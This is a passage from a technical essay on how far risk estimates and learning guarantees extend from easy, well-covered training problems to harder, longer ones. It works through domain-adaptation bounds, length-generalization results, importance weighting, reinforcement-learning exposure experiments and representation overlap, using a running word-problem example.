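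Measuring distance in steps avoids the trouble with single digits, because ℓ(x) is then an average over all problems of a given length. Some models would easily satisfy the 10-point limit. If mistakes happen independently at each step, a model that fails on 4% of five-step problems fails on about 8% of ten-step problems (1 − 0.96²). But a model that can keep track of at most seven intermediate results might have an error rate of 4% up to seven steps and 100% from eight, a 96-point jump that no test on shorter problems would reveal.

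The limits of real models can be irregular, as experiments on addition show. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, succeeded on 60-digit ones. Increasing model size made little difference, and neither did adding more examples beyond a certain point.

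The steepest change within the region covered by easy data is only a lower limit on L. Suppose the error rates at one to five steps are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, so the steepest change is one point per step. A developer who uses this as L will conclude that u is at most 9% and the target risk at most 6.5%. This holds only if the error rate doesn't start to rise faster after the fifth step, and the easy data provide no evidence about that.

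Khan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the decision and working out which values of L would support it, rather than committing to one value in advance. In the Yahoo example, one of the new policies was certain to reach a click rate of 4.5% as long as L was at most 0.5. The model in the running example has an error rate of 4% at every easy length, so it meets a 10% limit on target risk if its error rate rises by no more than 4 percentage points per step.

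### Restricting the set of candidate rules

A hypothesis class can also limit what happens on hard problems, if the predictors in it cannot behave in completely different ways on easy and hard ones. The best-known bound of this type comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every predictor h in the class,

Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + d + λ.

Rₛ(h, h′) and Rₜ(h, h′) are the rates at which two predictors, h and h′, disagree on source and target problems. The disagreement distance d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of predictors in the class. It is usually written HΔH, and it is half the distance used in the impossibility theorems. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in the class achieves. The proof uses that predictor, h*, and takes four steps.

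1. If h is wrong on a target problem, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₜ(h*) + Rₜ(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, Rₜ(h, h*) ≤ Rₛ(h, h*) + d.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source problem, at least one of them is wrong. Hence Rₛ(h, h*) ≤ Rₛ(h) + Rₛ(h*).
4. Combining these gives Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + d + Rₛ(h*) + Rₜ(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

In the running example, d is 0.5 for a large neural network, so the bound is at least 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54, slightly above the full-loss limit.

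A narrower class of predictors gives a tighter bound. Suppose there are many kinds of operation, in the same mix at every step of every problem. Suppose also that each predictor in the class handles each kind in one fixed way, right or wrong, regardless of problem length, and that one mishandled operation makes the answer wrong. Two such predictors disagree on exactly the problems that contain an operation they handle differently. The gap between target and source disagreement is largest when they handle about a fifth of all steps differently. They then disagree on 64% of target problems and 46% of source problems, so d is about 0.18. If the class contains correct arithmetic, λ is 0, and a model with 4% source error has a target risk of at most 0.22. Its actual target risk would be about 0.07, which is higher than its source error because longer problems are more likely to contain an operation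 it gets wrong.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels for hard problems, because it includes a target error. Suppose the true rule is rule B from the two-rule argument, which adds 1 to the ordinary answer after five steps. Ordinary arithmetic is still perfect on the source but gets half of the target wrong. Unless a mistaken procedure happens to match the added 1, λ is 0.5 and the bound rises to 0.72. Enlarging the class to include rule B would bring λ back to 0 but would increase d.

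Even without any shift, the bound exceeds the source error by λ, which is then twice the lowest error in the class. Johansson and colleagues point out that their own bound is exact when source and target are the same. *Beyond Discrepancy* notes more broadly that theory based on the discrepancy between source and target rarely guarantees high target accuracy. The paper instead assumes that an unknown projection of the features unifies the two distributions.

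A more practical variant searches for a classifier that agrees with the trained model on the source but disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) describes error bounds based on this search and develops a version that accounts for overlap. If the true rule is among the classifiers searched, the increase in the model's error from source to target cannot exceed the largest increase in disagreement. The search needs no target labels, but that condition is again an assumption about hard problems.

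### Measuring overlap for a particular family of functions

Johansson and colleagues use assumptions about the loss to tighten their bound from the previous section, which charges the maximum loss where the source density is below a threshold ε. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the model's expected loss, as a function of the input, belongs to a known family. The new charge is the largest value, over all functions ℓ in the family, of

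|Σ (pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)) ℓ(x)|, summed over the inputs with pₛ(x) < ε.

Unlike the disagreement distance, this charge ignores differences between source and target in well-covered regions. Its size depends on the family. If the family contains every error rate from 0 to 1, the charge in the running example is 0.5 as before. Requiring the functions to be smooth does not reduce the charge by itself, since an error rate of 100% on every problem is smooth, so the family must also limit how high the error rate is. If it contains only functions that are at most 4% at five steps and rise by at most 10 points per step, the charge is 0.1 × (0.14 + 0.24 + 0.34 + 0.44 + 0.54) = 0.17. The bound is then 0.02 + 0.17 = 0.19, the same as with the Lipschitz condition.

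Bruns-Smith, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Overlap for Learning Under Distribution Shift*, apply a similar idea to overlap itself. A standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions is the χ² divergence, which equals the average squared importance weight minus 1 under overlap and is infinite without it. One can also write it as the largest value of

(Eₜ[g(x)] − Eₛ[g(x)])² / Varₛ[g(x)]

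over all functions g, where Varₛ is the variance over the source. In the running example, a function that is 0 on easy problems and 1 on hard ones has zero variance on the source but a different average on the target, so the divergence is infinite. Bruns-Smith and colleagues restrict g to functions that could plausibly describe how the outcome depends on the input. The resulting "tailored" divergence can be finite even when source and target have no inputs in common.

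If g must be a straight line in the number of steps, the divergence in the running example is finite: (5.5 − 3)² / 2 = 3.125. It corresponds to a set of balancing weights, which make the weighted source average of every straight line equal its target average. The weights for one to five steps are −1.5, −0.25, 1, 2.25 and 3.5. Applying them to error rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% gives an estimated target risk of 6.5%. The estimate is correct if the error rate continues in a straight line to 11% at ten steps.

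The straight-line assumption replaces the interval from 0.02 to 0.52 with a single number. Labels for easy problems could refute it if the error rates at one to five steps did not lie on a line, but they could not show whether the error rate departs from that line beyond five steps.

### Matching hard problems with easy ones

Chen and Xia avoid density ratios by using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another when moving probability costs its amount times the distance moved. In the running example, the average number of steps is 3 in the source and 5.5 in the target, and the cheapest plan moves probability by 2.5 steps on average. The plan also pairs source problems with target problems. Their bound is

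Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + Lₕ Lₚ W + L_y K.

W is the transport distance, and K is the average distance between the labels of problems paired by the transport plan. Lₕ limits how fast the model's output changes with the input, while Lₚ and L_y limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and the label, respectively. Several plans can minimize the transport distance but give different values of K, so Chen and Xia add a small penalty to the objective that makes the best plan unique.

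Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1 with an average absolute error of 0.04 on the source. For this loss, Lₚ and L_y are both 1. If neither the prediction nor the correct value changes by more than 0.02 per step, W contributes at most 0.05 and K is at most 0.05 (ignoring the small penalty), so the average target error is at most 0.14. The bound is almost uninformative for exact answers to word problems, because K is close to 1. Any two different answers are at distance 1 under the 0-1 loss, and paired problems almost always have different answers.

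Transport can also give a looser bound than necessary when the error rate itself is smooth. If the error rate rises by at most 10 percentage points per step, the transport bound is 0.04 + 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.29, compared with 0.19 from the earlier calculation. The earlier calculation compares every hard problem with five-step problems, but a transport plan has to use the entire source distribution, so it also pairs hard problems with three-step and four-step ones.

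Chen and Xia's estimate of K requires labelled target data, which they had in their experiments. In one, they trained a model on 60 families of enzymes to predict the temperature at which mutated versions change state, and tested it on 120 other families. The estimated bound was generally just above the test error and followed it closely, and differences between the labels of paired examples were the main reason for the poor results. On pictures of objects in different artistic styles, the bound was looser but still moved with the test error. The method can therefore help explain a failure once target labels are available. Without labels for hard problems, a developer has to assume a limit on K, which again means assuming that the correct answers change gradually.

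### When short inputs determine the rule

The two-rule argument works because rules A and B agree on every easy problem. If every pair of candidate rules disagrees on some easy problem, enough correctly labeled easy problems will eliminate all but one rule, and the full-loss charge disappears. Recent theorems on length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training, show how long the training inputs must be for this to happen.

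Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, consider rules that answer yes or no to strings of 0s and 1s. The learner receives an upper limit on the complexity of the true rule and the correct answer for every string up to some length. The required length is the smallest at which any two different rules within the limit disagree on at least one string of that length or shorter. A learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the data then finds the true rule, and no learner can guarantee this with shorter strings. Chen and colleagues show that this guarantee is equivalent to a form of finite identification, a 1967 notion in which a learner must eventually commit to an answer and be right.

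A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of c possible states. For finite automata, the required length is at most 2c − 2. Deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s takes two states, so strings of up to two symbols are enough if the learner knows that the rule has at most two states. Strings of up to five symbols are enough for any rule with at most three states.

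An automaton version of rule B gives the usual odd-or-even answer for strings of up to five symbols and the opposite answer for longer ones. It needs 13 states because it must also keep track of the length. Training on strings of up to five symbols rules out this automaton only if the developer assumes that the true rule has fewer than 13 states, an assumption the developer cannot check from the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a learner cannot in general know when it has seen enough examples, even if every candidate rule accepts only finitely many strings.

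A complexity limit does not help either for some kinds of rules, such as context-free grammars, which describe nested structures like brackets within brackets. Chen and colleagues prove that no computer program can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a grammar. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether two grammars describe the same strings, by comparing them on all strings up to that length, and this problem is known to be undecidable.

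The results for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, concern C-RASP, a simple programming language closely related to what transformers can compute. Chen and colleagues show that, for a class of one-layer programs, the required length of the training strings grows at most with the square of the largest number in the program. They also prove a bound for a restricted class of two-layer programs. Yang and colleagues prove that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general, nor for the corresponding transformers. A bound does exist if a transformer calculates with a fixed number of digits, but in the worst case the training strings must be exponentially long in the size of the program.

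These theorems assume ideal conditions, in which every short string is labelled correctly and the learner fits them all. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training on limited data can only be harder. The model in the running example gets 4% of easy problems wrong, so it does not fit the easy data, and we cannot infer anything about its errors on hard problems from a theorem about exact identification.

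Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, allow for small errors. They ask up to what length two transformers must nearly agree on all inputs to guarantee that they also nearly agree on all longer ones. Their proof replaces a long input with a short one that has almost the same effect on both transformers, for example because it contains each symbol in similar proportions. For one-layer transformers, the sufficient length grows with the size of the weights, the number of different symbols and the required accuracy. In experiments with small transformers on artificial tasks, the error levelled off as the test inputs grew longer, and training on longer inputs lowered the level it reached.

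Such a replacement requires short inputs that resemble the long ones. Izzo and colleagues note that if long inputs contain only symbols that never occur in short ones, no training length is enough, because the change could begin at any length. Hard problems that introduce new content, such as remainders after training without them, pose the same problem.

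## Partial overlap: when hard problems are rare but present

If even a small share of the labelled training problems are hard, the data identify the target risk. The developer no longer has to make assumptions about how easy and hard problems are related, because the labels show how often the model fails on the hard ones. However, the risk estimate has higher variance, because a few hard examples have to represent half of the users' problems.

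### Effective sample size

Suppose the labelling team in the running example now also has reliable answers to some problems of 6 to 10 steps, spread evenly over the five lengths. These hard problems make up a share p of 10,000 labelled examples, while half of the users' problems are still hard. The importance weight is 0.5/p for a hard problem and 0.5/(1 − p) for an easy one. With p = 0.01, the weights are 50 and about 0.505.

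The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. The usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where both sums run over the labelled examples. If the mean weight is 1, as it is under overlap, this equals the sample size divided by the mean squared weight.

| Hard share of training | Hard examples | Weight of a hard example | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
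|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 25.3 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 250 | 40 |
| 0% | 0 | none | 0.25 | 10,000 |

When hard examples are rare, the effective sample size is about four times their number, and adding easy examples barely increases it. In the 1% case, labelling another 90,000 easy problems would raise it only from 396 to 400.

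The last row is misleading. With no hard examples, every weight is 0.5, so the formula gives 10,000, as if the sample had come from the target itself. The formula measures only how uneven the weights are, and problems that never occur in training have no weights. The result can therefore depend on a single example. If one source problem in 10,000 is hard, the formula gives 4 for a sample of 10,000 with exactly one hard problem and 10,000 for a sample with none, which happens 37% of the time.

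Suppose the model fails on 30% of hard problems, so the target risk is 0.17. A developer can estimate this risk by measuring the error rates on easy and hard problems separately, using labelled examples held out from training, and averaging the two. The estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.045 with 100 hard examples and about ±0.14 with 10. For comparison, the full-loss interval is 0.5 wide.

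Describing problems in less detail raises the effective sample size but can bias the estimate. In *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, Wang and Rudin (2017) project inputs onto very few dimensions, often just one, before weighting them. They prove that this never increases the mean squared weight when the true density ratios are used. The bias is small if source and target barely differ in the discarded dimensions, or if those dimensions have little effect on the loss.

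In the running example, suppose the developer drops the number of steps and keeps only the topic, and the mix of topics is the same in training and in use. Every weight is then 1 and the effective sample size is 10,000, but the risk estimate is biased. With a 1% hard share, the estimated target risk is about 4.3%, while the true value is 17%. In a simulation without such bias, Wang and Rudin's method cut the test loss from about 0.26 to between 0.13 and 0.16. In another simulation, the bias severely hurt the method's performance, and on real data the method helped only sometimes.

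### The transfer exponent

The weights in the table are large but have an upper limit. They have none if the source density falls to zero at some point where the target density does not. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, describe such cases with a *transfer exponent*, γ. Let B(x, r) be the set of inputs within distance r of x, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two inputs. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C between 0 and 1 satisfies

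Pₛ(B(x, r)) ≥ C · (r/Δ)^γ · Pₜ(B(x, r))

for every r up to Δ and every target input x, except possibly a set of inputs with probability zero. The source may therefore become scarcer than the target in ever smaller neighbourhoods, and γ measures how quickly.

For example, suppose target inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the source density is 1.5x². Within a distance r of zero, the target probability is r and the source probability is r³. The source probability is therefore r² times the target probability, so γ = 2. The ratio of target density to source density is 1/(3x²), which grows without limit near zero, and its mean square over the source is infinite. Importance-weighting guarantees that need a finite mean square do not apply, but source examples still occur close to every target input.

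| Source and target | Density ratio | Transfer exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Running example with 1% hard problems | at most 50 | 0 |
| Source density 1.5x², target spread evenly | no upper limit | 2 |
| Source fills a square, target lies on a line through it | undefined | 1 |
| Running example without hard problems | undefined for half of the target | infinite |

In the third case overlap fails completely, because the target lies on a line, which has probability zero under a source distribution that fills the square. A learner can still use the source examples if the labels vary smoothly, because some lie arbitrarily close to every point on the line. Swapping source and target makes γ infinite. An eight-step problem has no nearby training examples of this kind when the training data stops at five steps.

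The exponent γ is 0 whether the share of hard problems is 50% or one in a million; the share affects only the constant C. The exponent therefore describes how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, but not how many examples a particular share requires.

Kpotufe and Martinet's main result concerns yes-or-no labels and combines nₛ source labels with nₜ target labels. They assume that the probability of a "yes" changes by at most a constant times distance^α between two inputs. A second parameter, β, is larger when fewer target inputs have a probability close to 1/2. For inputs of dimension d that are spread fairly evenly over the target's support, let d₀ = 2 + d/α. Up to constants, the smallest excess risk that any learner can guarantee is then

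(nₛ^(d₀ / (d₀ + γ/α)) + nₜ)^(−(β + 1)/d₀).

A standard nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the closest labelled examples, achieves this rate. Even knowing both input distributions exactly would not improve the rate, so adding unlabelled problems does not either.

The sum in brackets determines how many source labels are equivalent to a given number of target labels. The table uses 10,000 source labels with d = α = β = 1 and ignores the constants.

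| Transfer exponent | Target labels that the source labels are worth | Adding 1,000 target labels divides the error by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 10 | 22 |
| infinite | 1 | 100 |

Target labels start to make a large difference once their number exceeds the value in the middle column. They help most when the source covers the target poorly, and very little when γ is 0 and source labels are plentiful.

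The smoothness assumption is a poor fit for predicting exact answers to word problems, but it is more plausible for predicting whether a fixed model will answer a given problem correctly.

### Generalized importance weighting

Fang and colleagues designed generalized importance weighting for the case where the large training set has no examples from part of the target, but a small labelled sample from the whole target is available. Their method uses this sample, which they call the validation data, to put the uncovered part back into the training objective.

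1. Train a network briefly on the source data, and use its internal features to describe each input.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that a set of points occupies, to the features of the source data.
3. Split the validation data into covered examples, which fall inside this region, and uncovered ones. The uncovered share is an estimate of q, the uncovered mass.
4. Estimate importance weights by comparing the source data with the covered validation data, and apply them to the source losses.
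5. Add the losses on the uncovered validation data directly, without importance weights, and train the model on the combined objective.

With unlimited data, the objective is

(1 − q) · Eₛ[v(x) ℓ(x)] + q · (average loss on uncovered target inputs),

where v(x) is the density ratio between the covered part of the target and the source. In the running example, q = 0.5 and v(x) = 1 for every easy problem. The objective is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5u = 0.02 + 0.5u, exactly the target risk. Fang and colleagues' written formula has the ordinary weight of 0.5 in place of v(x), which would count the covered share twice and give 0.01 + 0.5u. Their algorithm avoids this error because it compares the source only with the covered validation data.

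They tested the method on three image tasks:

- **Odd or even.** The model learns to tell odd digits from even ones. The training images show only the digits 0 to 3. In one version the test includes all ten digits, and in the other only 2 to 9.
- **Coloured digits.** The training digits are all red, and the test digits are red, green or blue.
- **Object groups.** The model sorts images into 20 groups of five classes each, such as five kinds of fish. Training covers two classes from each group, and the test covers all five.

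The validation data contained two images per test digit in the first two tasks and ten per class (1,000 in total) in the third. The table shows test accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary weighting | Source training, then validation data | Feature alignment | Generalized weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, all digits | 80.5% | 88.3% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Odd or even, digits 2 to 9 | 75.1% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
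| Coloured digits | 39.5% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 93.9% |
| Object groups | 55.8% | 42.8% | 60.9% | 59.7% |

Feature alignment, an existing method that trains the network to give source and target examples of the same class similar features, did slightly better on object groups. Ordinary weighting scored 39.5% on coloured digits, which is about what a model would score if it recognised nearly all the red digits and guessed the rest.

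Putting uncovered validation examples in the covered set does more harm than the opposite mistake. It makes the method more like ordinary weighting. In a version of the odd-or-even task with 20% of the training labels wrong, Fang and colleagues deliberately moved 70% of the uncovered validation examples into the covered set, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 86.8%. Moving 70% of the covered examples the other way lowered it only to 93.6%.

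The method's main drawback is that it needs correct labels for some hard problems. In tests, it tolerated wrong training labels fairly well, but the validation labels were correct. Fang and colleagues also note that the validation data must follow the target distribution exactly and must not be very small. The method uses the uncovered examples for both training and validation, so its results on them can look better than they should. In the running example, a large network could memorise the answers to all ten hard validation problems and appear to have u = 0. The developer would need other hard problems to measure the real error rate.

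### Adding a few long examples

An early experiment suggested that a model might need very few hard examples. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. The models were almost perfect at the lengths in their training data, but failed completely when the first number had six digits.

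Jelassi and colleagues trained a model to multiply, using 5,000 values for the first number. When they made 50 of these values 35 digits long, the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on 35-digit multiplication and remained accurate on short numbers. They call this method train set priming. At least 25 long numbers were needed. The number required grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 for 1,000 training values to 100 for 100,000. Training first on short numbers and then on long ones took 1,000 long numbers, and the model lost its ability to multiply short ones.

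Priming the model by adding 35-digit numbers to its training set taught it nothing about the lengths between 5 and 35. When the added numbers had only even lengths, the model learned only even lengths. Jelassi and colleagues needed to add 500 numbers of all lengths, a tenth of the training set, to get above 95% accuracy at every length up to 35.

The figure of 50 also understates how many correct answers the model received. According to the paper, the training program kept drawing new second numbers during training, so 50 long numbers would give tens of thousands of different products. A computer can easily label all of these, but human labelers could not do the same for hard word problems.

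### Exposure before reinforcement learning

Later experiments tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can make up for missing hard examples. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

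The researchers pretrained transformers with about 45 million parameters on 67 million artificial examples. In the length experiment, the models had to replace every character in a string according to a fixed table. The familiar strings had five or six characters and the unfamiliar ones had seven. After pretraining, the models trained on 2,000 familiar examples with correct answers, then on 1,000 examples with GRPO. They varied the share of unfamiliar examples in pretraining and measured exact match, the share of outputs with every character correct.

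| Unfamiliar task | No exposure in pretraining | Some exposure in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Seven characters instead of five or six | 0%, before and after GRPO | GRPO adds at most 21 points, at a 12.5% share |
| Three steps instead of one or two | Complete failure, even after GRPO | GRPO adds 8 to 39 points as the share rises from 2.5% to 33.3% |
| Two familiar operations combined | 0%, before and after GRPO | 75% before GRPO at a 2.5% share; GRPO adds up to 10 points |

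These small shares still amount to many examples. In a pretraining set of 67 million, 2.5% is about 1.7 million and 12.5% is about 8.4 million, all with correct answers.

Exposure was not always enough either. In a reversed experiment, the familiar strings had six or seven characters and the unfamiliar ones had five. Even when a third of the pretraining strings had five characters, the models kept ending their outputs with the wrong number of filler symbols, and GRPO did not improve exact match.

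Ni and colleagues explain the failures without exposure with a theorem. Let Q be the probability that the pretrained model answers a given problem correctly. GRPO-like methods reward correct answers but penalise moving too far from the pretrained model. The best possible outcome of such training is a probability of

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ),

where a is greater than 1 and depends on how strong the penalty is. With a = 100, a problem that the pretrained model gets right 10% of the time ends up at 92%, and one at 0.1% ends up at about 9%. If Q is zero, it stays zero. The missing support here is in the model's distribution over answers to one problem, not in the distribution of problems. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but for a long answer it can be so small that training has almost nothing to amplify.

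Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that the difficulty of the added problems matters. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of several difficulty ranges. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the pretrained model almost never solved them, and learning stalled.

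They also varied how often a particular kind of story, such as one about teachers and schools, appeared in pretraining. The rare kind appeared only in two-operation problems, while the common kind appeared at all levels up to 20. If the rare kind made up at most 0.1% of pretraining, GRPO failed to teach the model to solve harder problems of that kind, even though half of the GRPO problems used it. With 1%, GRPO worked even for 20-operation problems.

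In another test with the same 1% exposure, transfer to the rare stories depended on their share of the GRPO problems. Transfer was small when they made up at most 1%. When they made up about 10%, or 20,000 problems, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose by more than 76 percentage points.

Both the number of rare examples and the range of levels they covered mattered. When the rare stories covered every level from 2 to 20 operations, they needed to make up only 0.1% of pretraining for substantial transfer, even if GRPO used none of them.

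### How many hard labels, and where

Measuring how well a fixed model does on hard problems takes far fewer labels than these training experiments used. In the running example, a 10% limit on target risk allows an error rate u of at most 16% on hard problems. If the model solves 18 out of 18 randomly chosen hard problems, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A model that makes some mistakes needs a larger test, and 12 errors in 120 problems would also be enough. About 100 labels are enough to estimate u to within 10 percentage points, and therefore the target risk to within 5 points. The test problems must not have been used to train the model.

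A random sample of users' hard problems measures the average error rate, which can be low even when errors are frequent at one length. To get the same assurance for each of the five hard lengths separately, the developer needs at least 18 labels per length, or 90 in all. If problems also span ten topics and two nesting depths, there are 100 combinations, and the minimum rises to 1,800 labels.

Which lengths the labels cover can matter more than how many labels there are. The table assumes that the developer has 100 hard labels and finds an error rate of 20% at every length tested. It leaves out sampling error and assumes the maximum loss at every length without labels.

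| Lengths with hard labels | Uncovered mass | Target risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 steps | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6, 8 and 10 steps | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 6 steps only | 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| 10 steps only | 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.44 |

Labels at ten steps would be especially useful if the error rate never fell as problems got longer. The error rate on hard problems would then be at most 20%, and the target risk could not exceed 0.12. But Jelassi and colleagues' model violated this assumption when it learned 35-digit numbers and none of the lengths just below. A test on even lengths alone would have missed every failure of the model that had learned only even lengths.

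Kpotufe and Martinet describe a procedure for choosing which target problems to label, building on 2015 work by Berlind and Urner. In its simplest form, the procedure starts with the labelled source problems and a chosen number k. It then requests a label for each unlabelled target problem that has fewer than k labelled problems among its 2k nearest neighbours.

In the running example, with distance measured in steps and k = 20, the procedure requests no labels for easy problems and 20 for each hard length, 100 in total. Kpotufe and Martinet's extended version comes close to the best possible error rate without being given γ, and with high probability requests no labels if the source coverage is good enough. But the procedure depends on how distance is measured. If distance counts only steps, a five-step problem about a new topic appears to be covered.

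All of these numbers assume that the hard labels are correct. If 5% are wrong, the measured error rate on hard problems can be off by up to 5 percentage points, however large the sample. Mistakes by the original labelers can be worse than random ones, because rule C from the two-rule argument always gives the answer they would give, which is wrong on 30% of hard problems. Testing rule C on nine randomly chosen hard problems with correct labels would reveal at least one error with a probability of 96%, but testing it against the labelers' own answers would never reveal any.

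## Overlap in representation space instead of input space

A developer who can't get labels for hard problems can look for overlap between easy and hard problems in a learned representation instead of in the inputs. The training data contains no eight-step problems, but the representation may give an eight-step problem the same features as a shorter problem in the training data. If the representation keeps everything that determines the answer, labels for easy problems also apply to hard problems with the same features. The developer cannot check this condition using only labelled easy problems and unlabelled hard ones.

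### Why detailed descriptions rarely overlap

Suppose a developer describes word problems by yes-or-no features of their wording, such as whether they mention money. Each feature is present in 50% of source problems and 60% of target problems, independently of the others. The table shows how well the best possible classifier can tell source from target problems in an equal mix, and how importance weighting affects 10,000 labelled problems.

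| Features | Accuracy of best classifier | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.04 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 63% | 1.5 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 84% | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 92% | 2,600 | 4 |

Overlap formally holds in every row because the source can produce every combination of features. In practice, it fails entirely because small differences add up.

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* proves that this is a general problem. The paper compares treated and untreated patients, but the mathematics is the same for source and target. In an equal mix of the two, strict overlap with limit a means that, given any input, the probability that it came from the source is between a and 1 − a. No classifier can then be more than 1 − a accurate. For p independent features with variance 1, the source and target means can differ by at most

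√(1 / (a(1 − a)) − 4) / √p

on average. With a = 0.1, this is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000, so strict overlap forces the two distributions to be nearly identical in most features. The restriction is weaker if the features are strongly correlated, since many of them then carry the same information.

Trimming, a common remedy that drops poorly covered inputs, may leave very few inputs. With 1,000 of the wording features, the best classifier is 99.93% accurate, so the paper's bound implies that at most 0.7% of the problems meet the limit a = 0.1.

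The paper therefore suggests changing the features instead of the sample. Overlap in a summary r(x) is enough if the correct label depends on x only through r(x) and the predictor also uses only r(x). If the wording features affect neither the answer nor the model, the developer can drop them all, and the weights return to 1.

A more detailed summary of a word problem is usually more likely to include everything relevant, but it makes overlap between easy and hard problems less likely. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes the same trade-off for treatment effects, where measuring more characteristics of each patient makes overlap between treated and untreated patients less plausible.

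### A representation that hides the extra steps

A representation is a function φ that maps an input x to features z = φ(x), and a second function f makes the prediction from z. One useful representation would replace the story in a word problem with its arithmetic. "Anna buys 3 apples and eats 1" and "Ben finds 3 coins and loses 1" would both become 3 − 1. If the training problems are about shops and the users' problems are about farms, this representation restores overlap without changing any answer. It does not help when the users' problems have more steps than any training problem.

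A representation that keeps only the first five steps of each problem removes the gap in the running example if the first five steps of longer problems look like ordinary five-step problems. All problems of 5 to 10 steps then have the features of five-step problems. These features account for 60% of the target and 20% of the source, so their weight is 3, while shorter problems have weight 0.5. The mean weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, so the check from the section on importance weighting shows no uncovered mass.

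With error rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% at one to five steps, the estimated target risk is 5%. But the model now answers an eight-step problem with the result of its first five steps, which is almost always wrong, so the true target risk is about 52%.

The estimate fails because covariate shift no longer holds. Problems with the same features z now have different correct answers in source and target. Johansson and colleagues point out that covariate shift in x carries over to z for all distributions only if φ is invertible, meaning that the features determine the original input. But under an invertible representation, no hard problem shares its features with an easy one, so the uncovered mass stays the same. To create overlap, a representation has to give hard problems the same features as easy ones, which is safe only if those problems also have the same answer.

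### Two representations that the data cannot tell apart

Many adaptation methods learn φ and f together by minimising the source risk plus a penalty on the distance between the source and target distributions of z. A well-known example is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). Its encoder computes the features, a label classifier predicts the answers, and a domain classifier predicts whether the features come from the source or the target. Training adjusts the encoder to make the labels easy to predict and the domains hard to tell apart.

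Johansson and colleagues give an example in which this objective does not distinguish a perfect representation from a useless one. The inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The source is spread evenly over the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target over the other two. The label is 1 if the second coordinate, x₂, is positive and 0 otherwise. The representation may keep only one coordinate, and f may be any threshold function.

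If it keeps x₁, the rule "answer 1 if x₁ < 0" fits the source perfectly. If it keeps x₂, the rule "answer 1 if x₂ > 0" does. (The printed example uses "> 0" for both coordinates and names the wrong representation as the failing one.)

| Quarter | Distribution | Correct label | Answer from x₁ | Answer from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | Source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
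| Upper right | Target | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower left | Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each coordinate is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both source and target, so the distance between the feature distributions is zero for both representations. The source error is also zero for both. The target error is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

As in the two-rule argument, the data would look the same if the true label depended on x₁ instead of x₂. Johansson and colleagues stress that the example satisfies a strong assumption, namely that some representation has identical source and target distributions and allows perfect predictions in both. But the learner has no way to recognise that representation.

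### The information-loss term

Johansson and colleagues add a term to their bound for this kind of failure. Let Lₛ(z) be the expected loss on source problems with features z, and Lₜ(z) the expected loss on target problems with the same features. Their definition of the information loss simplifies to

η = Σ pₜ(z) [Lₜ(z) − Lₛ(z)].

The target risk is the sum of pₜ(z) Lₜ(z), so

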